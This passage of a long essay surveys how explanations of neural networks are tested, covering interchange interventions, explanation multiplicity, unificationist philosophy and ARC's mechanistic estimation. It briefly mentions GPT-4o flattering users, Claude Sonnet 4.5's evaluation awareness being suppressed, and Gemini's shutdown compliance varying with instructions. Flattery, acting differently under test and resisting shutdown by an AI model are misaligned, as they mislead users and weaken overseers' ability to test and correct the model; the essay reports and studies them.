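*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) includes an example where this score differs from ordinary accuracy. A small network takes two true-or-false inputs and gives the right output for all four combinations, so checking outputs alone would reveal no error in the proposed explanation. That explanation has two intermediate steps, and each can be tested with 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 swaps. The network's output differs from the explanation's prediction in 6 of them, so the interchange accuracy is 26 ÷ 32, or 81.25%.

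Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "no" and "not" in complicated ways. A network based on BERT, an early language model, got 88% right, and an older type of network got 46%. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT-based network partly followed the logical steps the dataset's designers had used to work out the answers. They showed no such structure in the other network.

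The same study contrasts these tests with probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to read a piece of information from a model's activations. A probe can find information that the model never uses. The researchers showed this with a simple network in which the information a probe finds has no effect on the output.

A real model may not compute in discrete steps. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tested explanations of how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, adds three numbers from 1 to 10. From layer 5 to layer 11, the explanations in which the model had added only two of the numbers had intermediate accuracy, which suggests that it doesn't move from one stage to the next in discrete steps. The explanation in which it had already added all three was perfectly accurate in every layer. But this doesn't prove that the model had added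 them, because activations that hold the three numbers separately would pass the same test.

### Backup parts and unused routes

Ablation can miss a part that matters. Suppose the adding network has a spare group of units that adds the first two numbers only when L is inactive. When researchers ablate L, the spare group does the addition, the answer is still 6, and L seems to do nothing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) calls this kind of compensation the Hydra effect. Kevin Wang and colleagues saw it in 2022 while tracing how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about the mango. Some attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, normally copied the right name into the answer. When the team disabled those heads, other heads copied the name instead.

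Philosophers illustrate this problem with a backup assassin who shoots only if the first one misses. The first assassin causes the death, even though the victim would have died anyway. Researchers can keep a backup from taking over by holding it at its usual activations while they ablate the main part, but they have to know where the backup is. The commenter on Leo Gao's essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* gave this kind of self-repair as a practical reason to doubt that anyone could understand a model one question at a time. Swaps are less vulnerable to this problem in the adding example, because L stays active and the spare units don't turn on.

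Swaps can also mislead in the opposite way, by changing the answer through a route that the network doesn't normally use. This can happen when information is spread over many units, so researchers can't cleanly swap any group of units. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines a method for such cases. Researchers convert the activations to new coordinates with a reversible map, swap some coordinates, and convert the result back. They usually find the map by training it until the swaps produce the predicted outputs.

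Suppose a model has two units, P and Q. P is 1 when the partial sum is large and 0 when it is small, but it has no effect on later units. Q does affect later units, but it is 0 on every ordinary input, so neither unit helps convey the size of the partial sum. The pair can also be described by its total, P+Q, and its difference, P−Q, which are both 0 when the partial sum is small and both 1 when it is large. If researchers copy only the total from a large-sum run into a small-sum run, the total becomes 1 and the difference stays 0, so P and Q both become ½. Q then affects later units, and the answer may change just as the explanation predicted.

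*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over such dormant pathways. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that activating them can produce an explanation that misrepresents the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other arguments, that the explanation still lets people predict and manipulate the model. Méloux and colleagues think that clarifying the purpose of the explanation resolves the dispute. That is correct but incomplete. An engineer who wants to steer the model can use the pathway, but someone who asks why the model gave a certain answer in an ordinary run needs a different explanation, because Q was 0 in that run.

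### Several explanations that pass the same test

Méloux's team also asked whether these tests single out one explanation. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute this in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is true but not both. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

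The network was small enough for the researchers to try every circuit in it. They ran each circuit on its own, and 85 gave the right answer every time. They found an average of 535.8 consistent ways to read the units in each of these circuits as logical steps. They also started with two algorithms and searched for groups of units that could be carrying out the steps. In 159 cases, including some for each algorithm, the interchange accuracy was 100%. Together, the two searches produced more than 45,000 explanations of a network that does one trivial task, and most of them are incompatible with one another.

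The problem grew with the size of the network. As the researchers increased each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The team left out the larger circuits to keep the search manageable, so these counts are too low.

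The researchers kept the behaviour and the standard of success the same throughout, so the conflict here doesn't come from the different purposes people may have for an explanation.

The result is probably due in part to how simple the task was. Two true-or-false inputs have only four combinations, which puts few constraints on an explanation. When the researchers trained networks on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, but it didn't fall significantly further beyond four functions. The researchers also found competing explanations in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

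Two 2026 studies of language models disagree about how serious the problem is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examined Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters. Changing the inputs while keeping the task the same led to circuits with different parts, but the circuits were functionally interchangeable. If so, they are not rival mechanisms. *Explanation Multiplicity* instead varied seven choices that researchers make in the analysis, and found circuits that were not interchangeable. Both findings could be true, since the studies varied different things.

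The number of rival explanations may also depend on how confident a model is in its answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models and found that rivals were common when a model was unsure and less common when it was confident.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit discovered with one variant of a task can fail to reproduce the model's behaviour on another. The model may use several mechanisms for what a researcher considers one task. The paper's method therefore groups examples by how similar the model's computations are, then looks for a circuit in each group.

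Méloux's team considers several responses. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help enough, since rejecting a completely different one for having one more unit seems arbitrary. Researchers could require a causal reason for every part they leave out, or demand that an explanation pass several kinds of test. They could also accept more than one explanation as valid, as physicists do with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results.

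Philosophers also disagree. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has one ideal explanation, based on the structure it has learned. Williams and colleagues deny that there is one true way to divide a network into parts, and would judge each division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Both views can be partly right. A network's weights determine one set of calculations, but people can summarise those calculations in many ways, and a test that accepts tens of thousands of summaries is too weak.

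### When the map does the work

The map between an explanation and a network can itself compute a value that no single part of the network records. Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small example. A device takes four inputs in two pairs, and it outputs "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One design checks each pair and then compares the results. Another checks the first pair, works out the final answer directly from all four inputs, and copies that answer to the output. No single part of the second design records whether the second pair matches, but the final answer and the result for the first pair together determine it. Under a map that calculates it from those two values, the second design responds to interventions exactly as the first does.

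Philosophers of mind faced a similar difficulty when they tried to define when a physical system carries out a computation. If any mapping between the system's states and the computation's states is enough, far too many systems qualify.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the difficulty also affects interchange tests. With no limit on how complicated the map can be, any algorithm for a task passes the test on any network that meets five conditions:

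1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. Every layer has some possible activations that would lead to each output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

When every input leads to different activations, the activations identify the input. A complicated enough map can therefore recover the input, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and produce activations that make the network output that answer. Because the map carries out the algorithm, the network may use a completely different one.

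The researchers then showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used the task of naming who received the mango, and an algorithm that first checks which of the two people is the giver. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest had learned the task. With a complicated map, interchange accuracy was 100% for untrained models with random weights, at every size. These untrained models could not do the task, so they did not even meet the theorem's last condition.

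*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which a careless analysis found apparent activity in a dead fish. A perfect score on an untrained network is a similar warning that an analysis can appear to find something that isn't there.

The first of two main replies is that the map should work on cases unlike those researchers used to find it. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't guarantee this. Their map succeeded on new examples that used people's names from its training data, but interchange accuracy was low when the names were new.

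The other reply is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones, which can rotate the activations but not bend them. Linear maps could not match the algorithm to untrained Pythia models, and their accuracy on the 410-million-parameter model rose roughly as the model got better at the task. This suggests that linear maps measure something about the model, but the researchers say they can't justify that formally. The maps were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so even they may partly learn the task. Allowing only linear maps also assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is strong evidence that they don't store all of it this way.

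Simple maps can also mislead researchers. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can combine causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the step a researcher is looking for. In one experiment, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations, which are more restricted, failed to find meaningful structure in tasks that needed a more flexible map. An interchange accuracy of 100% therefore means little unless researchers also report how the same kind of map scores on an untrained network and on unfamiliar inputs.

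### Whether this is still prediction

An interchange test has the form of a prediction test. The explanation implies that the answer will be 12, and the score is the share of such predictions that are correct. Someone who defends the predictive criterion can therefore treat a swap as another kind of input. Including swaps matters a great deal, because all seven accounts of L in the table predict the same answer, 6, when nobody intervenes.

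Williams and colleagues would agree with much of this. They think it is misleading to contrast a model's mechanism with its behaviour, because researchers learn what a part does by seeing how it affects the output. A pattern in a model's errors can also be evidence about its mechanism, for example if Haiku's wrong answers were sometimes ten too high.

But the explanation also includes a claim that ordinary forecasts don't need: that the network holds the partial sum at L. Sutter's maps correctly forecast the results of swaps even though the corresponding claim about the untrained network was false. More swaps of the same kind would not have exposed the error, but swaps with unfamiliar names did, and forecasts about those swaps are predictions too. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise think the best way to study which maps to allow is to look at generalisation and prediction.

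Researchers score a causal test by how well the explanation predicts the effects of changing the model's internals. Those predictions are evidence about the mechanism only if the map between the explanation and the network doesn't itself perform the computation attributed to the network. Even then, two descriptions might predict the same result for every possible intervention and differ only in how they group the network's calculations into steps. Choosing between them would require another standard, such as simplicity or usefulness.

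### From single circuits to whole systems

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that safety requires understanding how a whole system works. Methods such as LIME each answer a narrow question, and even combined, their answers don't explain how the parts of a network work together. Developers can't test every input, so they need to know enough about the system's organisation to anticipate how it will respond to new ones.

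Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed this weakness, and a method that highlighted the label as important would not have explained why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who studied the network found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand. A similar weakness in an airport weapons scanner would be dangerous. Kästner and Crook do not say that anyone predicted the mistake from the neurons before seeing it, so the example is better evidence for their claim about explaining failures than for their claim about preventing them.

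Their main example is the study by Chris Olah and colleagues of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The team found a circuit of about 50,000 parameters, spread over five layers, that detects curves by building them up from simpler lines. To check that the circuit responded to curves in general and not to particular curved objects, they tested it with artificial images that varied in colour and fill. One of them then used the team's explanation to set the weights of a new network by hand, and this network responded to images much as the original circuit did. This is a demanding test because a researcher who builds a copy from an explanation can't rely on a fitted map to make it work.

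Detecting curves is only a small part of what InceptionV1 does, and the network is far simpler than a modern language model. In response to worries about scale, Kästner and Crook argue that researchers can look for recurring patterns instead of examining every parameter, and that findings about one model may carry over to others. They accept that the work is slow and expensive, but see an advantage in this, because requiring some mechanistic explanation before a risky system goes into use would allow time for a democratic political response.

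Christopher Potts, one of the researchers who developed interchange interventions, is more doubtful about what the field has done for safety so far. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), he discusses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that flattered its users to an extreme degree. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of circuits or activations played a part. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the time when such tests start to fail.

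Potts was writing in August 2025, shortly before Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by altering its activations. That safety test made real use of the model's internals, but it didn't require understanding the whole model. Kästner and Crook give a good reason to want that broader understanding, but the studies of CLIP's neurons and the curve circuit don't come close to providing it.

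One way to make the task easier is to train networks that are simpler inside. Gao reports in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that his team at OpenAI trained sparse models, in which most of the weights are zero. He compares the results with the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, which contains more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and leaves out the layers between the attention heads. In the sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons are enough to explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity, and a person can often understand the circuit fully in a day.

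The sparse circuits also passed a somewhat stricter ablation test. Researchers usually replace everything outside a circuit with average activations from the task they are studying. In the adding example, those averages could still contain information that the input was a sum. Gao's team removed that information by using averages from all the model's training text. Gao acknowledges that the test is still weaker than causal scrubbing. He also acknowledges that neurons and connections picked at random from the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits his team chose. The team also had to train these models from scratch. Gao thinks researchers could probably extend the technique to existing models, perhaps by linking a sparse model to part of an existing one.

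## Testing whether an explanation covers many behaviours with few principles

Researchers who trace circuits one at a time could end up with thousands of correct but unconnected causal accounts, each covering one narrow behaviour. On the unificationist view of explanation, a few principles from which all the same behaviours follow would explain more.

### Friedman's facts and Kitcher's patterns

Michael Friedman set out this account in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974). His main example is the kinetic theory of gases, which assumes that molecules obey the laws of mechanics. Before the theory, physicists had to accept several gas laws as separate facts, including Boyle's law, that the pressure of a gas rises as its volume shrinks, and Graham's law, about how fast gases diffuse. With the theory, they could derive both from the laws of mechanics, which also cover planets and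 pendulums. Friedman concluded that science increases our understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept without explanation.

Facts are hard to count, because anyone can join two laws with "and" and call the result one law. Friedman proposed a definition to prevent this, but Philip Kitcher argued that it didn't work. In *Explanatory Unification* (1981), Kitcher counted patterns of argument instead. A pattern is an argument with blanks in it, plus instructions for filling the blanks and a record of which lines are premises. We can write the account of Haiku's last digits as a pattern:

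1. One number ends in α.
2. The other number ends in β.
3. The last digit of α+β is γ.
4. So the model's answer ends in γ.

If we fill in 6 and 9, the pattern gives the last digit of both 36+59 and the year in the *Polymer* citation.

Kitcher judges a set of derivations by how few patterns it uses, how stringent they are, and how many accepted statements it yields. A pattern is more stringent if fewer arguments fit it. The pattern "Training made the model output α, so the model outputs α" covers every output of every model, but it would have covered any other output too, so it has almost no stringency. Kitcher makes the same point with a pattern in which everything happens because God wants it to. On his view, a derivation explains only if it belongs to the set that best unifies everything we accept.

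### Economy and direction

A short description can cover many facts without explaining them. Critics of the unificationist account point to Linnaeus's classification of plants and animals, which organised much of what was known about species without showing why they had their features. The claim that Haiku adds by carrying the one is an even clearer example. It covers Haiku's correct sums more simply than the parallel paths do, but it appears to be false.

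Kitcher can answer that his measure applies to everything we accept, including the results of tracing and swapping Haiku's features. Unlike the carrying rule, the parallel-path account covers those results. This is a good answer, but it works only after someone has looked inside the model. If researchers had only the outputs and preferred the account with fewer principles, they would have chosen the wrong one.

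Kitcher also has to say why a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow and not the reverse, without assuming which one causes the other. He starts from how we generally explain an object's size, which is by describing how the object came to exist and what has changed it since. This pattern covers flagpoles, mice and objects in the dark. Adding a second pattern that derives sizes from shadows would give us one more pattern but no new conclusions, and if we used it to replace the first, we could no longer derive the sizes of objects that cast no shadow. Either way our beliefs would be less unified, so the derivation from the shadow does not explain the height.

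This reply doesn't work when derivations in both directions are equally economical. The philosopher Eric Barnes pointed out in 1992 that Newton's laws let us derive a planet's earlier positions from its present one as easily as its later ones. The two kinds of derivation cover equally many facts, but a planet's position today doesn't explain where it was last year.

The problem is less serious for neural networks, because developers know from a network's design the order in which it computes. An explanation that accounts for the input by the answer is backwards, however compact it is. Someone judging explanations can rule out those that don't follow the network's order, then prefer those that cover many behaviours with few principles.

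### Explanation as an estimate

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *AlgZoo* (2026) sets out a technical standard that resembles Kitcher's but has a different origin. ARC is a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It holds that explaining why a trained network performs well means producing a mechanistic estimate of its performance. This is a number, such as the network's accuracy, deduced from the network's structure without running the network on samples.

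If a network has to choose among ten options, we might estimate before any analysis that it is right 10% of the time. This estimate is mechanistic but crude, so the centre needs a way to grade estimates. One of its two methods is surprise accounting, which adds up how much of the network's performance still looks like a coincidence. It measures surprise in bits, where an event with a probability of 1/2ⁿ has n bits of surprise.

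total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term covers any fact about the network that the explanation includes without a further reason, such as a certain weight being positive. The second covers whatever is still unexpected about the network's actual accuracy, given the explanation.

Suppose a network chooses correctly between two options 1,000 times in a row. Without an explanation, each correct choice is as surprising as a coin landing heads, so the total surprise is 1,000 bits. A table of the 1,000 answers doesn't lower the total, because the table itself takes 1,000 bits to specify. A principle that covers all 1,000 cases can lower it a great deal, because we count the principle only once. Surprise accounting therefore favours explanations that cover many cases with few assumptions, as Kitcher does, but it uses a single scale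 instead of his three separate considerations.

The centre considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. That number roughly measures how far training narrowed down the possible weights.

### A network with ten parameters

The centre's smallest worked example is a network whose only parameters are ten weights. It reads two numbers and has to give the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two. It gets about one in 13,000 wrong.

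The researchers also built a perfect version by setting its weights by hand, and this version is easier to follow. It has two units, A and B, that output 0 when their total is negative. Given 5 and then 3, the network first sets A to 5 and B to 0. When it reads the 3, A computes 3−5 = −2 and so outputs 0, while B computes 5−3 and outputs 2. The score for the first position is A−B = −2, and the score for the second is B−A = 2, so the network picks the second position, which holds the 3.

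The trained network's weights are less tidy. The researchers proved that its score for the second position minus its score for the first is always

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and a₀ and a₁ are positive. If a₀ and a₁ were equal, the network would always be right. Their values depend on which of six regions the pair of inputs falls in. In four regions they differ, but never in a way that changes the answer. The other two regions contain the pairs of nearly equal numbers, where a small imbalance could matter, and there a₀ and a₁ differ by only about one part in 2,048. If a₀ is larger by that much, the network will wrongly choose 1.0003 as the smaller of 1 and 1.0003.

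On a graph of the two inputs, these mistakes fall in two thin wedges, each with an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian. The test inputs follow a bell curve that makes every direction on the graph equally likely, so the error rate is the wedges' share of a full circle, which is 2π radians:

(2 × 1/4,096) ÷ 2π ≈ 1/13,000

The researchers deduced an error rate very close to the one they measured. The deduction took a handful of calculations, whereas an equally precise estimate from sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

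| What the explanation reports about the network | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of four regions | 4 bits |
| That a₀ and a₁ match to one part in 2,048 (2¹¹) in each of two regions | 22 bits |

The deduction leaves almost no surprise about the accuracy, so the total is about 40 bits. The centre thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation, since training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal, and it is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. The match is a judgement, because nobody measured the amount of optimisation. The size of the weights only sets an upper limit on that amount, which would be 320 bits if each weight is a 32-bit number.

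The researchers checked the regions more or less one by one. This would not work for much deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and the explanation would soon contain more bits than the weights do.

### Matching random sampling

The centre's other way to grade an estimate is to compare it with what we would get by running the network on random inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well, and calls this the matching sampling principle. Roughly, it holds that every network has an explanation, with a length at most proportional to the network's size, that allows an algorithm to achieve

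squared error ≤ variance of the network's output ÷ N

in about the time it takes to run the network N times. The variance measures how much the output differs from one input to another.

The algorithm also has to be mechanistic, a term the Alignment Research Center has not formally defined. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives the working rule, which is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose that a network takes 20 binary digits, that a rough analysis puts its average output at 0, and that it then outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic algorithm adjusts its estimate only for the 100 inputs it has checked, out of 1,048,576, and gives about 0.0001. If the network always outputs 1, this estimate is far too low, and the algorithm can improve it only by checking more inputs or by using an explanation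 of why the output is always 1.

The first version of the principle had a loophole, because an explanation could just state the answer. Such an explanation is as empty as the claim that the model outputs α because training made it do so. The final version tests whether an explanation covers many cases by requiring the algorithm to use one explanation to answer questions that the testers choose at random. If there are enough possible questions, a list of all the answers would be too long to count as an explanation.

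Knowing a network's structure can make deduction require far less computation than sampling. If an output occurs only when three independent conditions hold, and each has a probability of one in a million, the output has a probability of one in 10¹⁸. Researchers could estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million samples, but would need about 10¹⁸ to estimate the output's rate directly. The centre hopes to use such deductions to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic.

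### From 32 parameters to 432

The next network in *AlgZoo* has 32 parameters and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. The researchers used approximate symmetries in its weights to treat similar cases together. Their method did about as well as sampling, and they believe they more or less fully understand the network, though they are less sure than they were about the ten-parameter one.

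The researchers did not manage this for a network with 16 units and 432 parameters, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what several of its units approximately do. One holds the largest of the numbers before the most recent one, and another holds the amount by which the most recent number exceeds that. Others help to compute the largest number when one particular number is left out. This helps because leaving the 9 out of 3, 9, 7 makes 7 the largest, and 7 is the second-largest in the full list. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

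But the handmade network has 22 units, and the researchers could not match most of the trained network's units to units in it. Most of the 11 units they had not explained are densely connected, and the researchers' approximations had larger errors for more complex units. The hand-built copy of InceptionV1's curve circuit behaved much like the original, but the handmade network only performs the same task as the trained one, so it is weaker evidence about how the trained network works.

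In January 2026 the centre challenged other researchers to estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy mechanistically with as little error as sampling. This is demanding because sampling with 10,000 runs has a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points (√(0.953 × 0.047 ÷ 10,000)).

Nobody appears to have met the challenge, but two readers who commented on *AlgZoo* made progress. One found a simple formula that accounted for about 99% of the variation in four units' activations. The other described how the network uses a rotating pattern of activations to encode the position of the second-largest number. When someone asked for an estimate of the accuracy, with the correlations deduced from the weights rather than just observed, the second reader gave further analysis but no estimate. In June 2026 the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* still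 described good estimates for trained networks as difficult "even for tiny models". The contest it announced was for networks with random weights.

The Alignment Research Center has had more success with random, untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) presents an algorithm that starts with a bell curve for the inputs and works out the approximate distribution of activations layer by layer, without running the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions were more accurate than sampling across a very wide range of amounts of computation, and some needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations. According to the accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), nobody knows whether such methods can match sampling as the number of layers grows.

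This algorithm handles a huge variety of networks with one pattern of reasoning, as Kitcher would want, but it depends on those networks having no learned structure. Training can produce large departures from the bell curve that the algorithm doesn't track, and an explanation of a trained model would have to describe them.

A stronger version of the principle has since turned out to be false. The centre had conjectured that a mechanistic estimate could always beat sampling by a logarithmic factor, not just match it. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is possible for several kinds of random and worst-case problem, but that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The counterexample does not affect the original principle, which requires only that the estimate match sampling.

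Even if every network has a good explanation, researchers need a way to find it. David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the centre, objects in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that an algorithm with a limited budget would have to choose which parts of a model's behaviour to explain, and that nobody knows how to make it choose well. According to a later reply, the centre's newer plan doesn't need this step.

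Most cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could efficiently learn more from its code than from its outputs. If a model's weights were scrambled this way, studying the finished model would be hopeless, so the centre wants to build up the explanation during training, as the structure forms. *A Mike's-Eye View* says the centre's researchers don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into a usable explanation.

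In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 essay, the centre's executive director thinks it very likely that models such as GPT-5.6 have good explanations in principle, but puts the chance that finding them is not much harder than training the models below 50%.

### Shorter proofs from better explanations

A mechanistic estimate can be wrong because it may rest on unproved assumptions, such as that two quantities are independent. Gross and colleagues (2024) developed a stricter test called compact proofs. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), this method turns an explanation of a network into a program that proves a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A better explanation should bring this bound closer to the true accuracy, reduce the calculation the proof requires, or both.

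We can prove how accurate a small network is by trying every input. If a network adds pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, this takes 10,000 runs, gives the exact accuracy, and requires no understanding. But suppose we know that the network works out the last digit of each answer from the last digits of the inputs alone. We can then prove that it gets the last digit right by checking only 100 pairs of digits. If the tens digits have a slight influence, the proof has to allow for their worst possible effect, so it guarantees a lower accuracy.

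Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees and more efficient proofs. Because the program checks the network's actual weights, a plausible but false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, only a weak one or a proof that takes too long. The method could help settle disputes like one Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe, in which two teams gave apparently valid but incompatible explanations of the same model.

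Compact proofs have so far been practical only for small networks. In larger models, many features share units and interfere with one another, and researchers don't know how to prove anything informative about accuracy when there is so much interference.

### What current methods leave out

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Explanatory Virtues Framework lists qualities that they think make an explanation more likely to be true, drawn from several philosophical accounts of good theories. They use it to assess clustering of inputs or activations, sparse autoencoders, circuits, and compact proofs. They conclude that current methods often neglect simplicity, unification and general laws, and they think compact proofs are promising because they take account of many of the qualities on their list.

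Researchers who study circuits mostly examine them one at a time, and they don't usually count it in an explanation's favour that it uses the same parts for two related tasks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved. One finding that does unify different behaviours is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. There is evidence that models reuse induction heads for many tasks.

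Simplicity is hard to assess because researchers have not agreed on a definition. It could mean the number of things an explanation mentions, the number of bits needed to describe it, or the length of the shortest program that could generate it. The choice of definition can change which explanation looks best. Researchers usually prefer a sparse autoencoder that describes each set of activations with few features. When Ayonrinde and colleagues instead preferred the shortest total description, they avoided an unwanted tendency for one feature to split into several.

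The framework also gives a formula for how well an explanation accounts for several observations together:

co-explanation = log [P(all the observations) ÷ (P(first) × P(second) × …)]

Each P is the probability that the explanation gives to an observation. Suppose an explanation gives each of two behaviours a probability of 1/2 but implies that a model will have both or neither. The probability of both is then 1/2, rather than the 1/4 it would be if the behaviours were independent. The fraction is therefore 2, and the score is log₂ 2, or one bit.

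This formula does not measure unification as Friedman and Kitcher understood it. If a single law implies every observation with certainty, all the probabilities are 1 and the score is 0, yet Kitcher would regard the law as an excellent unifier. The framework defines unification as an average of the same quantity, so that definition has the same problem. The law would get some credit for simplicity, which is measured separately, but the two formulas measure how closely observations are connected, not how few principles they follow from.

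### Explanations that people cannot read

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations that people can understand, but the Alignment Research Center does not require this. *Competing with sampling* describes explanations in a formal language that might be as long as the network and "as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net". People would see only the estimates that an algorithm produces from the explanation. The centre accepts that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for this. Yet a summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* presents the matching sampling principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

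An explanation as long as the network may not unify anything, because it could replace a list of weights with an equally long list of facts. Such an explanation would satisfy the matching sampling principle but not meet Friedman's standard. Surprise accounting is stricter, because it counts every fact the explanation leaves unexplained. The centre's recent idea that an explanation should compress the weights is also closer to Friedman's view.

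An explanation with few principles could still be unreadable. De Regt and Dieks would say that people don't understand a network through a theory unless they can see what follows from the theory. Friedman might be more accepting, since he wanted a notion of understanding that didn't depend on what particular people find familiar.

Mathematicians faced a similar question in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their proof relied on a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Mathematicians could follow the strategy and learn that the theorem was true, but some complained that the proof didn't show them why. If the centre succeeds, its researchers will similarly know how the estimating algorithm works and why they can trust it, without knowing why a particular model behaves as it does.

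Arguably, the algorithm understands the model instead. It would use one explanation to answer many new questions, which Crook and Kästner count as part of understanding. Unlike an exact copy, it would also have to deduce its answers from the model's structure. An auditor who needs to know how often a model fails can use the estimate without deciding whether the algorithm understands the model.

People could also learn about causes by comparing the algorithm's estimates for different instructions. If it estimated how often Gemini would allow a shutdown under unclear instructions and under clear ones, the difference would show that the wording matters, as Google DeepMind's runs did. Neither the runs nor the estimates would show how the wording changes what happens inside the model.

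## Checking explanations written by another trained model

The Alignment Research Center would accept an explanation that nobody can read. Other researchers want explanations in plain English, and more of them than people have time to write, so they train a second model to write them. Training requires a score that a computer can calculate millions of times. A program can't score the explanations directly, because nobody knows the true explanation of an activation, but it can score predictions. If an explanation implies what the target model will output, or what its activations are, the program can compare that prediction with the real result and reward the second model for a match. Prediction is then used both to train the second model and to judge its finished explanations.

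### Describing single neurons

The idea began as a way to grade explanations, not to train the model that wrote them. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write short descriptions of individual neurons (units) in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. GPT-4 received passages where a neuron was most active and described what they had in common. A simulator then predicted, from the description alone, how active the neuron would be on each word of other passages. The score measured how closely the predictions correlated with the real activations. If the real activations on five words were 0, 0, 8, 0 and 4, predictions of 0, 0, 10, 0 and 5 would correlate perfectly, because they are exactly proportional to the real values.

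Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this score can't distinguish what a neuron responds to from something that merely occurs alongside it. Suppose a neuron responds to French, and all the French passages in the sample are recipes. The description "recipes" would score well until someone tested it on a French legal contract, which would also activate the neuron.

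Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, gave OpenAI's descriptions two harder tests. The first checked whether a neuron was active on all the inputs that referred to the concept in its description, and on no others. The second intervened on the neuron to check whether the model used it to represent that concept. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates and "little to no causal efficacy". This may be partly because a neuron that responds to many unrelated things may have no short, accurate description. Either way, a good score for predicting a neuron's activations was not evidence that the model used the neuron as described.

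### Training an interpreter to predict

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) went further in *Predictive Concept Decoders* and trained the interpreter itself on prediction. They worked at Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for examining AI models, and studied Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta.

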